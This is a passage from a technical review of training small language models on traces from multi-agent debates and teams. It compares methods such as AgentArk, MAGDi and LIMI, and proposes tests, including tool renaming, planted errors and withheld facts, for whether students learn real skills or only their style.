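In mathematics, including the reasoning in the training examples matters. Training on answers alone lowered four of the five scores, and rewritten solutions gave the best result for every student except the strongest. Rewritten solutions added an average of 5.0 points across the five students, but only 2.5 without Gemma. Most of the gains from step rewards are about one point, which is roughly the standard error of a single score on GSM8K's 1,300 or so test questions.

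On the medical questions, training on the team's reasoning did no better than training on answers alone. Step rewards worked best of the three team methods, but the three weakest students scored 4.5 to 6.3 points higher when trained on answers alone, and the other two did about equally well either way. This is probably because the questions test recall of medical facts more than reasoning.

Some of the transfer to unfamiliar tasks may not come from the debates either. Llama 3 8B gained 3.9 points on the medical questions after training on maths debates with step rewards, but it gained the same amount in the baseline, after training on bare maths answers. The gain therefore probably comes from something simple, such as learning the expected answer format.

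Step rewards raised all ten scores in the table, whereas each of the other team methods lowered some. But for an 8B student, they took about 160 hours of GPU time, compared with 6 for raw traces and 8 for rewritten solutions, not counting the debates.

### More agents and larger students

Enlarging the team from five agents to 10 or 20 did not help the 0.6B student and sometimes made it worse. The 8B student improved slightly with each increase, but by less each time. Luo and colleagues suggest that a small model can't absorb long and varied reasoning. The results on open-ended tasks fit this explanation. After training on maths debates, the 8B Qwen student's word-overlap score for summarising meetings rose from 14.9 to 17.8, while the 1.7B student's rose from 14.8 to 15.6.

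But small students don't always gain less. On GSM8K, the 0.6B student gained 6.7 points from training on rewritten solutions, more than any other student except Gemma, but lost 2.9 points from training on raw traces. Small students may therefore need the debate rewritten before they train on it.

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, replacing a 0.6B reward model with an 8B one changed average scores by between −0.07 and +0.14 points. These results do not support their claim that the size of the reward model matters more than the size of the student.

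### Scores for the quality of reasoning

To find out whether the students also reasoned better, Luo and colleagues had another language model score their solutions on four qualities. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better.

| Measure | Untrained | Raw traces | Rewritten solutions | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the problem into steps | 2.75 | 3.13 | 3.38 | 3.23 |
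| Checking intermediate results | 2.41 | 3.48 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| Locating errors | 1.97 | 2.19 | 2.91 | 2.78 |
| Coherence | 1.88 | 2.25 | 3.07 | 3.96 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 1.92 | 1.64 | 1.56 | 1.80 |

The student trained on rewritten solutions did better than the one trained with step rewards at breaking problems into steps and at locating errors. The two were practically level on checking, and the step-reward student had a large lead in coherence. The paper's text nevertheless says that the step-reward student scored highest on all four qualities. Locating errors is the closest of the four to what a supervisor does, and ordinary SFT did at least as well on it as the expensive step-reward method.

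Perplexity ranks the methods differently. The student with the most coherent reasoning had the highest perplexity of the three trained students. This can happen because perplexity here measures how well a student predicts reference solutions, not how well it reasons in its own words, and SFT trains a model to predict similar text. Perplexity does not track accuracy either, since training on raw traces lowered both the 0.6B student's perplexity and its GSM8K score.

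The four quality scores come from one judging model and a sample of 100 questions per dataset. A model judge may give higher scores to phrases that sound like checking, even if the check could not have found a mistake.

### Separating the discussion from the teachers

An older study, *MAGDi* (Chen, Saha and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to isolating the team's own contribution. It had GPT-4, Bard and Claude 2 discuss 1,000 questions from each of five datasets for up to three rounds, and stored each discussion as a graph. Each node is an answer with its reasoning, marked right or wrong, and an arrow runs from each answer to the later answers from models that had read it. In the airline example, the hasty refund would be a node marked wrong, with an arrow to the offer of credit.

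A 7B student, Mistral, then trained on three objectives at once:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \mathcal{L}^{+} + \beta \mathcal{L}^{-} + \gamma \mathcal{L}_I$$

The weights α, β and γ balance them. $\mathcal{L}^{+}$ is the ordinary SFT loss on right answers. $\mathcal{L}^{-}$ uses the wrong ones as a contrast. The software computes a score between −1 and 1 from the student's internal representation of each solution, and the loss for a right and a wrong solution is

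$$\max(0,\; 1 - s^{+} + s^{-})$$

so it reaches zero only when the right solution scores at least 1 point higher. $\mathcal{L}_I$ trains a small extra network to classify each node as right or wrong, using the nodes connected to it. The extra network is gone at test time, and the student gets only the question. The contrast changes how the student represents wrong solutions, so it affects what the student writes only indirectly.

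Chen, Saha and colleagues added these parts one at a time, which gives the following average accuracy over the five datasets.

| Training data | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | |
| GPT-4's right answers | 52.3% | 6.1 |
| All three teachers' right answers, before discussion | 53.8% | 1.5 |
| Right answers from after the discussion as well | 54.8% | 1.0 |
| Wrong answers as a contrast | 55.5% | 0.7 |
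| The graph | 56.9% | 1.4 |

More than half of the total gain came from GPT-4 alone, and the discussion can account for at most 3.1 of the 10.7 points. Even that contribution is uncertain because each row also adds training data. GPT-4 supplied at most 1,000 right answers per dataset, while the three teachers together could supply 3,000 before any discussion, and nobody trained a student on three GPT-4 answers per question for comparison.

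About half of the graphs contain no discussion, because the three teachers agreed from the start. The graph did not help most where the teachers talked most, as it should have if the structure of the discussion were valuable. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 785 of the 1,000 graphs contain discussion, and the graph added 0.8 points. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, only 281 do, and the graph added 2.1 points, which is five questions on a test of 229. Ignoring the direction of the arrows, which shows who replied to whom, also made almost no difference. The graph does have some effect, since connecting every node to every other lowered scores by about 2 points on average.

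The trained student closed about a third of the gap to the team, which averaged 79.2%. Chen, Saha and colleagues also give a second set of scores for the same team, averaging 74.7%. GPT-4, the team's best member, scored 74.6% alone, so by the second set of scores the discussion added only 0.1 percentage points.

The student wrote 217 tokens per question and the team 970. The student can recover some accuracy by using more tokens. When it answered each GSM8K question ten times and took a vote, its score rose from 52.3% to 67.4%, though the ten answers took more tokens than the team's whole discussion. Voting raised its score by 15 points, compared with 11 for the student that learned from GPT-4 alone. Learning from several teachers seems to have made the team-taught student's answers more varied, which makes voting more effective.

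*SMAGDi* (2025) builds on this method and adds a fourth objective, which aligns the representations in different parts of the system.

### Putting the student in the debate

The students described so far learned from discussions they took no part in. In *Debate, Reflect, and Distill*, Zhou, Huang and Liao (2025) have the student, again a 7B Mistral model, debate GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. After each round, the software compares the answers with the known solution. Agents that were wrong reflect on their mistakes and get feedback from those that were right, and all the agents read the reflections and feedback before answering again. The criticism therefore concerns the student's own mistakes, as in Zeng and colleagues' experiments on corrective data.

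The student first does SFT on the right answers, without the discussion. It then trains on pairs of answers from the same round, one right and one wrong, using the same kind of preference loss as *Agentic-DPO*. The context for each pair includes the previous round's answers, reflections and feedback. In the airline example, the context would include the supervisor's objection, the preferred answer would be the offer of credit, and the rejected answer would be another refund.

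| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 24.0% |
| Best single teacher (Claude 3.5), SFT | 35.2% |
| Debate, SFT only | 36.0% |
| Debate, SFT and preference pairs | 38.2% |
| The MAGDi method on the same debates | 27.2% |

The average covers three science subjects and MATH. With SFT alone, the student trained on the debate scored 0.8 points higher than the student trained on the best single teacher. The preference pairs added another 2.2 points, but the single-teacher students had no preference stage, so that gain may come from the training method rather than the debate.

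In the last row, MAGDi fell 8 points short of the best single teacher, though it had beaten the best single teacher by 4.6 points in its original study. Zhou and colleagues used the official code and suggest that training on three objectives at once may not suit debate data. Neither result is a reliable guide to how MAGDi will perform on a new dataset.

The student also learned something about checking its work. On physics questions, it scored 34.8% on its first attempt, 36.9% after reflecting on its answer and 37.5% after playing a teacher who reviews the answer. A student trained without the reflections and feedback scored about 31% after the same extra steps. Zhou and colleagues do not report that student's first-attempt score, so its lower scores could come from worse answers or worse corrections. The physics test has only about 325 questions, so the gains from checking amount to about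 seven and nine questions.

### Students that rejoin the team

Distilled models can also work as a team again. In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (Feng, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026), three models answer a set of questions together, each trains on the team's answers, and the improved models form the next team. The loop runs up to three times, and the developers keep the version that does best on validation questions.

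Over 15 tasks, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and teams by 14.9%. The teams may have gained more because training on a team's output also makes a model a better team member. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) found such an effect with a 4B model trained on debates, which did better in a team of five after only 125 training steps than a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning did after 200.

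With three specialised models, a router that sends each question to the model most likely to answer it well gave the best results. Merging the models' parameters into one model came second, and debate came third. Neither routing nor merging involves messages between agents, so conversation was not what made the loop work.

Models can improve by training on their team's answers even when the team performs worse than they do alone. On TableMWP, a set of maths problems about tables, the three models averaged 61.9% alone, while their debate scored 42.5%. After training on the debate's answers, they averaged 72.5%. *R* is therefore −55%, although the models improved by 10.6 points.

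Feng and colleagues do not explain this case. Debate may have failed because the models could write only 512 tokens per answer, and the students may have learned the reasoning without picking up the failures caused by that limit. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports that debate training made answers 22% to 36% shorter, which helps under a tight limit. The gains from this training persisted when the limit was doubled, so brevity was only part of the benefit.

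According to *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025), a single model that trains repeatedly on the results of debates often stops improving because the final answers are so similar in style and method. Feng and colleagues partly avoided this by also training on each model's own answers and those of the strongest model, which improved results by 4.67% over training on the team's answers alone.

### Seventy-eight examples against ten thousand

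For agents with tools, the most striking comparison comes from *LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). Four PhD students worked with GPT-5 on 78 programming and research tasks, retrying each one until it succeeded. The students acted as supervisors, and their feedback stayed in the traces alongside the tool results. *LIMI* then trained GLM-4.5, a 355B-parameter model, on the 78 traces. It trained other copies on 260 traces from CC-Bench or on part of the Chain-of-Agents data, which had taught a 32B model most of its web research ability.

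The main test was AgencyBench, a set of ten long tasks. The last column is the average of the published scores on seven other tests of programming, science and customer service.

| Training data | Examples | AgencyBench | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45.1% | 42.1% |
| LIMI | 78 | 73.5% | 45.6% |
| Chain-of-Agents, code | 10,000 | 47.8% | 38.0% |
| Chain-of-Agents, web | 7,610 | 36.7% | 32.4% |
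| CC-Bench | 260 | 29.2% | 43.5% |

LIMI scores 25.7 points higher on AgencyBench than the model trained on the 10,000 code examples. Xiao and colleagues in one place give this lead as 53.7 percentage points, but 53.7% is the relative improvement. They conclude that careful selection matters more than quantity.

The result shows that thousands of a team's traces can do little for a strong model, or even harm it, as copying a supervisor harmed the students on WebShop. It can't show why, because the datasets differ in size and almost everything else. GPT-5 and a person wrote LIMI's traces, while an automated team of other models wrote the rest. LIMI's tasks also resemble the test's. The query that illustrates its data asks for a Gomoku game in five stages, from a basic board to an advanced computer opponent, and one of the ten AgencyBench tasks is to build a Gomoku game in much the same way.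 It is unclear whether the training set included that query.

The software matters as well. Xiao and colleagues collected the LIMI traces in the same command-line environment used for the test, so the student had already practised with the test's tools. Without that environment, its average on the other measures was 50.0%, compared with 48.7% for the untrained model. CC-Bench is also a small dataset, and training on it lowered the AgencyBench score by 16 points, so having few examples is not an advantage in itself.

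LIMI is also larger than it sounds, since its traces average 42,400 tokens and total 3.3 million. A fair comparison of teachers would keep the tasks, software, student and training recipe the same, as Yang and colleagues did for their four terminal agents.

### Student, task and method

Weaker students usually gain more points from the same traces. When Zhou and colleagues trained two students on the same debates, Mistral's score on MATH rose from 8.0% to 17.3%, while Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 45.8% to 48.0%. But Llama kept improving in the preference stage and Mistral did not, which suggests that a weak student learns the basics quickly and then reaches its limit. If the airline's student already checks most fares, its developers should therefore expect a small gain and test the student on the cases it gets wrong.

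In AgentArk, reasoning tasks benefit more than tasks that depend on knowledge. The contrast is smaller in the evolution loop, where gains were 16.8% on reasoning, 12.7% on knowledge and 7.5% on general question answering. Combining models with different specialities can bring together different facts, while running five copies of one model only produces different attempts at the same question. The evolution loop's gains were also about twice as large for specialised models (19.6%) as for general-purpose ones (10.0%).

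AgentArk's own test of a mixed team was less encouraging. Gemma gained 1.9 to 2.7 points on GSM8K when the debate used five different models, compared with 12 to 15 when it used five copies of the 32B model, although the training questions may have differed between the two setups. Using different teachers seems to help only if the student can follow all of them.

The training method often matters as much as the team. When Feng and colleagues used a merged model as the teacher and trained on text the students had written, they beat the next best method by 0.3 to 1.5 points on all four tasks they tested.

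### The missing control

None of these studies trained a student on traces from a single agent that had used as much compute as the team. This matters because a single model often matches a team on an equal budget, as Tran and Kiela found, and newer studies of debate had similar results. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared voting with debate at 980 budget settings. Voting did at least as well at 93% of them, and debate was significantly better at 0.5%. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models. Debate scored 3.3 to 6.6 points higher than a single answer but had no lead over a vote among nine answers.

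AgentArk includes two experiments that come close to the missing control. In the first, the teacher was a vote among separate answers, with no discussion. Training an 8B student on the resulting traces changed its GSM8K score by less than half a point with each of the three methods, whereas debate traces had changed it by −1.4, −1.1 and +0.9 points. In the second, a model trained on its own attempts gained 0.99% on GSM8K, compared with 1.62% for AgentArk's step rewards, so most of the gain was available without a team.

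Training on traces from AgentVerse, a system that gives agents different roles, had almost no effect either. The 8B student scored 88.17% on GSM8K before training and between 88.12% and 88.53% afterwards. On the medical questions, where it had more room to improve, it went from 59.65% to at most 59.85%. Luo and colleagues present these results as evidence that their approach works with any kind of team, but the largest change is about five questions on GSM8K.

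There is still a case for team traces. Shi and colleagues argue that a single teacher passes on its own biases and tends to produce shallower traces. A debate can also overturn a wrong majority, which a vote cannot. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, and teams of identical models overturned 42.9%. So even when a debate and a vote are equally accurate, only the debate contains examples of one agent persuading others that they are wrong. The control would test whether a student learns more from those examples.

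For the airline, the single-agent teacher would be the worker's model, with the supervisor's criteria in its instructions and about two attempts at each request. The developers would keep an attempt that passes the final check they use for the team. They would then train one student on these traces and another on the team's, using the same requests, the same number of target tokens and several random seeds. If both students succeed about 70% of the time, each would need around 4,200 test requests for a difference of two percentage points to reach two standard errors, or somewhat fewer if both are tested on the same requests.

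## Testing whether the student learned the skill or only its appearance

A control student shows how much the team's traces helped, but not what the student learned from them. One airline student might read the tor descriptions to work out which tool supplies the fare rule, while another might have memorised that a call to "lookup_fare_rule" comes after a booking record. If the tools are the same as in training and the requests are similar, both students make the same calls and get the same score. They differ only when something changes, such as the tool's name.

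### Renaming the actions

*What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation), which renames an agent's actions but keeps the tasks, the descriptions of the actions and their effects the same. Software between the agent and its environment replaces the names in everything the agent reads, then translates the agent's calls back before the environment runs them. If the agent uses an old name, the software returns an error. One version of the test uses synonyms, so "search" becomes "find". The other uses meaningless symbols such as "z1", so the agent has to rely on the description to know what an action does.

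Let *s*₀ be the score with the original names, *s*₁ the score with synonyms and *s*₂ the score with symbols. The gap is

$$G = s_0 - \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2}$$

and a large gap suggests that the agent depended on the old names. (Gu and colleagues' results show the same quantity with the opposite sign.)

The evaluation covered 16 environments, six from the benchmark AgentBench and ten from another, AgentGym. The AgentBench tests included AgentLM and Agent-FLAN, two published families of agents fine-tuned on traces from that benchmark, and general-purpose models from OpenAI. The table shows scores out of 100 on WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent can only search and click.

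| Agent | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 | −7.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 | 18.5 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 57.4 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0 | 49.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0 | 39.3 |

AgentLM-14B has the best shopping result in the table with the original names, but it almost completely fails at the task with synonyms. The symbols are a less reliable test because GPT-5 mini, which had not trained on these traces, also failed with them.

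AgentLM is a fine-tuned Llama 2, and the comparison doesn't include the original Llama 2, so some of the fragility could have been there before fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning four models on AgentGym's traces and testing each one before and after. The table shows some of the results. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks, and SciWorld is a set of simulated science experiments.

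| Tasks | Model | Training | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 14B | Before | 50.5 | 49.0 | 45.0 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3 14B | After | 55.0 | 44.0 | 36.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 3 4B | Before | 7.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma 3 4B | After | 30.5 | 10.5 | 4.5 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3 8B | Before | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 |
| SciWorld | Qwen3 8B | After | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 |
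| WebShop | Qwen3 14B | Before | 9.6 | 9.4 | 9.7 |
| WebShop | Qwen3 14B | After | 88.9 | 84.0 | 81.8 |

The untrained models' scores change little under the new names, so the new names don't make the tasks much harder. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3 14B's ALFWorld score by 4.5 points under the original names, but under the new names the fine-tuned model averaged 7 points less than the untrained one. A developer who looked only at the usual score would have chosen the fine-tuned model, even though it does worse when the names change.

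The results on SciWorld and WebShop are more encouraging. About 40% of Qwen3 8B's improvement on SciWorld survived the renaming, as did more than 90% of Qwen3 14B's on WebShop. On both sets of tasks, all four fine-tuned models scored higher than their untrained versions with both kinds of new name. So training on traces taught the models something about science experiments and shopping, as well as a habit of writing particular words.

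That habit is easy to see in the runs. In one WebShop task, a fine-tuned agent got a message that "click" was invalid and that it should use "press", then wrote "click" again. On SciWorld, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B made 13 to 14 calls per task to actions that no longer existed, compared with at most 0.15 before fine-tuning.

Agent-FLAN's training was meant to separate reasoning from the format of a call, and renaming often lowered its scores less than AgentLM's. After renaming, its scores rose by about two points on operating-system and web-browsing tasks and fell by half a point on database tasks. Gu and colleagues treat the link between these results and its training as a correlation, because they ran no experiment to isolate the training's effect. The gap between scores under the original and new names is also useful only for a skill that the agent has. Agent-FLAN scored 0 on AgentBench's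 household tasks under the original names, so its small gap there means nothing. Similarly, Qwen3 8B solved 80% of a maze game before fine-tuning and 16% afterwards, and renaming the moves then raised its score to 26%.

Gu and colleagues suggest that agents learn what actions mean when they have few actions and many traces to learn from. SciWorld has 26 renamed actions and ALFWorld has 13, whereas a database query environment, where renaming made little difference, has one. AgentLM's failure on WebShop, which has only two actions, doesn't fit this explanation.

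*One Task, Many Interfaces* (Tajdini, Kaur and Qi, 2026) reproduced the WebShop failure with AgentLM-7B, whose score fell from 78.9 to 5.5 when "search" and "click" became "find" and "press". But the model scored 75.7 when the actions had neutral, numbered names. In Gu and colleagues' test, it scored only 2.4 when the names were meaningless symbols. The result evidently depends on which new names are used and how the software inserts them, so a test needs more than one set of new names.

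Tajdini and colleagues then trained AgentLM-7B to make the same choices under neutral names as under the original ones. Its score with "find" and "press" rose to 76.0, without any new shopping traces. This suggests that the model could already shop, but its earlier training had tied the skill to two words. The extra training didn't help when the researchers swapped the names so that each one suggested the other action. The model scored zero both before and after it.

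### Offering both names at once

Gu and colleagues' other measure, Interface Reliance (IR), gives the agent a choice. The instructions list every action under its old name and a synonym, and both names work. For task *k*, let *n*<sub>old,*k*</sub> and *n*<sub>new,*k*</sub> be the number of calls under each name. Over *K* tasks,

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{n_{\text{old},k}+1}{n_{\text{new},k}+1}\right)$$

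An IR of 1 means no overall preference, and an IR of 3 means the agent favours the old name about three to one. Each environment runs twice, once with the old names listed first and once with the synonyms first, because agents may favour whatever comes first.

The logarithm stops a few long runs from dominating the result. In one environment, GPT-3.5 had many tasks with a single call under the new name (a ratio of 0.5) and many with 20 calls under the old name (a ratio of 21). The formula gives 3.2 for those two ratios, while their ordinary average is 10.75, almost all of it from the longer run.

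On SciWorld, IR was between 0.22 and 1.08 for models without the fine-tuning and between 2.65 and 7.69 for the fine-tuned ones. On AgentBench's household tasks, two AgentLM models reached 15.5 and 9.9. But the AgentBench test renames only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION", so those high values show dependence on a format rather than on tool names.

On WebShop, the same two models had IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, even though renaming had reduced their scores almost to zero. An agent can therefore show no preference between two names and still fail when it has only the new one. The formula also gives 1 when an agent makes no valid call under either name, so developers should check the counts behind the ratio and use IR together with the gap.

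Both measures can help a developer decide when to stop training. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B for eight passes through a set of traces. On database tasks, the early passes raised the ordinary score and IR but lowered the score with new names. Later passes reversed much of that drop. On SciWorld, the gap between the two scores lasted throughout training, so more training doesn't reliably close it.

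### Style and ability in earlier imitation

The worry that a student model will copy only appearances predates agents. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, and GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends.

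However, on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, a 7B model scored 17 before this training and 10 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The imitating models did match ChatGPT's style closely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, they did so 81% of the time, up from 13%, and GPT-4 judged 98% of their answers authoritative in tone, up from 57%. Confident, well-organised answers had misled the raters. The model that scores reasoning quality in AgentArk also judges by reading text, so it could be misled in the same way.

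Imitation of one narrow task worked much better. After training on 6,000 ChatGPT examples written to resemble Natural Questions, the 7B model scored 22 and a 13B model rose from 20 to 27. An airline student is closer to this case because it has to learn one job rather than everything its teachers can do.

### What reasoning students copy

Newer experiments test the same question on long chains of reasoning. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, created synthetic traces that copy the stylistic patterns of successful reasoning. Students trained on these did about as well as students trained on real traces, and performance improved even when the synthetic traces led to wrong answers.

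*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) tests the content of a trace separately from its structure. With 70% of the digits in the training traces corrupted, a student still averaged 62%, 4.3% below one trained on correct traces. Removing words typical of reasoning also made little difference. Deleting, inserting or shuffling steps did far more damage, so the student was copying more than vocabulary and needed traces whose steps followed logically. Content still mattered, since corrupting every digit brought the average down to 2.7%. For a converted team trace, this suggests that the sequence of draft, objection, lookup and new offer matters more than the supervisor's exact phrasing.

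Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, found evidence of both imitation and real learning in the same models. They gave problems in arithmetic, logic and common sense to DeepSeek-R1, to six students distilled from it and to six comparable models without that distillation. They then compared the length of each model's reasoning with the time people had needed for the same problems. The correlation was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.53 for the comparison models and 0.34 for the students. The students also used about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as the comparison models. So they had copied the length of the teacher's reasoning without learning which problems need it. But they were also more accurate than the comparison models, averaging 90.0% against 85.7% overall and 96.4% against 83.9% on syllogisms. The accuracy result is firmer,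 because human response time is an indirect measure of how hard a problem is for a model.

Two other studies offer evidence of real learning. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model with one trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model often wrote "wait" and "maybe", which the other model almost never did. This difference in word counts may mean that the distilled model explores more alternatives, but transfer to new kinds of problem is better evidence. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), students trained on their own attempts at short mathematics problems in English came close to their teacher's level on problems in Chinese and on problems with long chains of dependent parts. This happened mainly when the teacher and student had the same origin, and a stronger teacher of different origin produced smaller gains.

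The results conflict less than they seem to, because a student can copy a style, improve because of it, and still lack a particular ability that the style suggests. Developers therefore have to test each ability separately and run every test on the untrained model as well.

### Renamed tools for the airline

The airline's developers would run the same requests with the original tool names, two sets of synonyms and one set of neutral names, leaving the tool descriptions unchanged. They would then measure the share of the student's improvement over the untrained model that remains after renaming. Suppose that with the original names the student handles 75 of 100 requests and the untrained model handles 60. If the scores after renaming are 72 and 59, 13 of the 15 points remain, and the student is relying on the descriptions. If they are 62 and 59, only 3 points remain, so most of the improvement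 depended on the names. A student trained on traces with role tags needs the same test for its tags.

A harder version of the test adds a better tool under a new name. Tajdini and colleagues tried this on a 3B model trained by reinforcement learning to call functions. The request was for a cost-effective option, and the new tool was a cheaper equivalent of the familiar one. Accuracy fell from 73.3% to 29.3%. Giving every tool a neutral name raised it to 46.0% without further training. With neutral names still in place, varying the tools during training raised it to 51.5%, and also penalizing the model for changing its choice when only the presentation changed raised it to 53.6%. With the original names and tool order, the model trained with the penalty scored only 28.7%, because the familiar name belonged to the more expensive tool. The airline could run this test by marking the old fare-rule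 lookup as out of date, adding a current one and recording which one the student calls.

### Planted errors and clean runs

To test whether the student can correct itself, a developer stops a run after the booking record appears, writes the hasty refund offer into the student's own turn, and lets the student continue. A repair counts only if the student looks up the fare rule, rather than just saying it will, and ends with the right offer.

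The error has to be in the student's own turn, because Tsui found that models correct the same error much more readily in a user's message. The gap was 41.4% even for Claude Sonnet 4. Testing both placements is still useful, because a student that corrects the error only in the user's message knows the rule but isn't applying it to its own work, while one that corrects neither probably doesn't know the rule. Some of the errors should come from the student's own failed runs, because those are harder to catch than invented ones.

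The same test needs clean runs, in which the draft offer is already right and the lookup supports it. In these runs, the developer counts how often the student changes a right offer to a wrong one. An extra check that leaves the offer unchanged only uses more time and tokens.

The numbers below are invented. Each model gets 100 runs with a planted error and 100 clean runs.

| Result | Untrained model | Student A | Student B |
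|---|---|---|---|
| Says "let me double-check" after an error | 4 | 100 | 55 |
| Says it in a clean run | 3 | 100 | 10 |
| Repairs the error | 5 | 8 | 50 |
| Spoils a right offer | 2 | 6 | 3 |

Student A says the phrase whether or not there is an error, so the phrase carries no information about the draft, yet a judge that looks for checking would give Student A full marks. Its 8 repairs are too close to the untrained model's 5 to show any improvement, since the standard error of the difference is about 3.5. Student B says the phrase less often, mostly when something is wrong, and repairs half of the errors.

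The effect in use depends on how often first drafts are wrong. With *f* for the rate at which the student spoils right offers, the earlier formula for success, with error rate *e* and repair rate *r*, becomes

$$P = (1-e)(1-f) + e\,r$$

When *e* is 0.2, a student that never revised anything would succeed 80% of the time. Student A succeeds 76.8% of the time, so its checking does more harm than good. Student B succeeds 87.6% of the time. Checking raises the success rate only if *r*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 4 here. The ratio is 1.3 for Student A and 17 for Student B.

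*f* matters more when the first drafts are better, and 100 clean runs give only a rough estimate of it. Three spoiled offers in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.6% to 8.5%. Student B would still reach 83.2% at the top of that range, but a student with a smaller lead would need more clean runs before anyone could say that its checking helps.

Student A's low repair rate is realistic. Across eight reasoning models, Kang and colleagues found that more than 90% of the checks after a first answer only confirmed it, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The checking used 17% to 48% of the tokens and added 1.4 to 3.5 points of accuracy. When they varied the share of training traces with a real correction from none to all, the chance that a student followed a wrong answer with a right one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for a Llama model and between 3.6% and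 4.6% for a Qwen model. Those students trained on whole mathematics solutions, so the result may not hold for traces with tools and masked mistakes. It still shows why counting corrections in the training data can't replace this test.

Developers should also record what kind of error remains after an attempted repair. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) found that reflection raised models' pass rates on an open-ended task, but that the models repeated the original kind of failure in 85% of 567 reflection attempts. Similarly, a student that grants a refund too hastily may only reduce the amount when it revises its answer, without recognizing that it acted too hastily.

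### A withheld fact

This test measures whether the student looks up what it doesn't know or guesses based on what is usual. The developer makes two copies of each request, with the same wording and booking record. The fare-rule tool returns "not refundable" for one copy and "fully refundable" for the other. A student that always offers credit gets half of the runs right but never gets both copies of a request right, so the developer should score each pair as a unit. The log also shows whether the student looked up the rule before making the offer or afterward, when the result could no longer affect the decision.

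In a third copy, the tool returns an error. The student should ask the customer, try again later or pass the case to a person. Distilled models may be bad at this, as *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that they declined to answer only 8.15% of questions about events after their training cutoff.

A student's wording can also reveal a problem. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), a teacher could read verified solutions to competition mathematics problems, but the students it trained could not. When tested with only the questions, the students sometimes wrote phrases such as "the given solution". An airline student that refers to "the account note" when it has none has picked up the supervisor's way of writing. A student that writes no such phrases may still be guessing.

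If the student fails, a procedure from *Beyond Imitation* (2026) can help a developer find out why. The procedure gives the student part of a correct solution and measures how often the student completes the rest. A developer could give the airline student the booking record and the fare-rule result. If the student then makes the right offer, it can apply the rule but hasn't learned to look it up. If it still makes the wrong offer, more examples of lookups won't be enough.

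### Knowing when to stop

The students that copied their supervisor's shopping runs and searched until their turns ran out had learned to search but not when to stop. To test for this, a developer can group requests by how many lookups they need, then record how many the student makes. The developer also records whether each run ends too early, at the right time, long after finding the result that settles the request, or at the turn limit.

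Average length is a poor guide. In this invented example, both students average 3.4 lookups.

| Lookups needed | Student C | Student D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 6.0 |

Student C has learned how long a typical run is, so it makes two unnecessary lookups on easy requests and stops too early on hard ones. Student D stops when it has the information it needs. Hu and colleagues' distilled models behaved somewhat like Student C. Their overall spread of reasoning lengths was close to the teacher's, but the problem-by-problem correlation with the teacher was only 0.32. Kang and colleagues likewise found that reasoning models do more checking on easy problems than on hard ones.

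The developer can also make one necessary lookup fail every time. A student that repeats the same call until it reaches the turn limit has learned to search, but not what to do when a search fails.

### The same traces without the critiques

All the tests above examine a finished student, so they can't establish whether the supervisor's critiques caused the results. That requires training another student on the same traces with the critiques removed. The actions, tool results, masked mistakes and number of training steps should stay the same, and each version needs several random seeds. Both versions then take all the tests.

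*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) makes this comparison for a web-browsing student. The student completed 41.5% of tasks when trained on traces that included the teacher's reasoning, and 33.6% when trained on traces without it. Cutting each passage of reasoning to 500 characters gave 31.0%, and cutting it to 250 gave 26.8%, both worse than removing the reasoning entirely. The student may have learned to stop mid-thought. Critiques should therefore be removed whole, along with any reply that makes no sense without them.

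Removing the critiques also shortens the training text and changes its style. To separate these effects from the effect of the critiques' content, researchers can train a third student on traces that contain critiques of the same length and tone taken from other requests. For example, an objection about baggage might follow a draft about fares. If this student does as well as the one trained on the real critiques, the benefit came from seeing more text or from the habit of pausing. If it produces "let me double-check" just as often but corrects fewer errors, the content of the critiques mattered.

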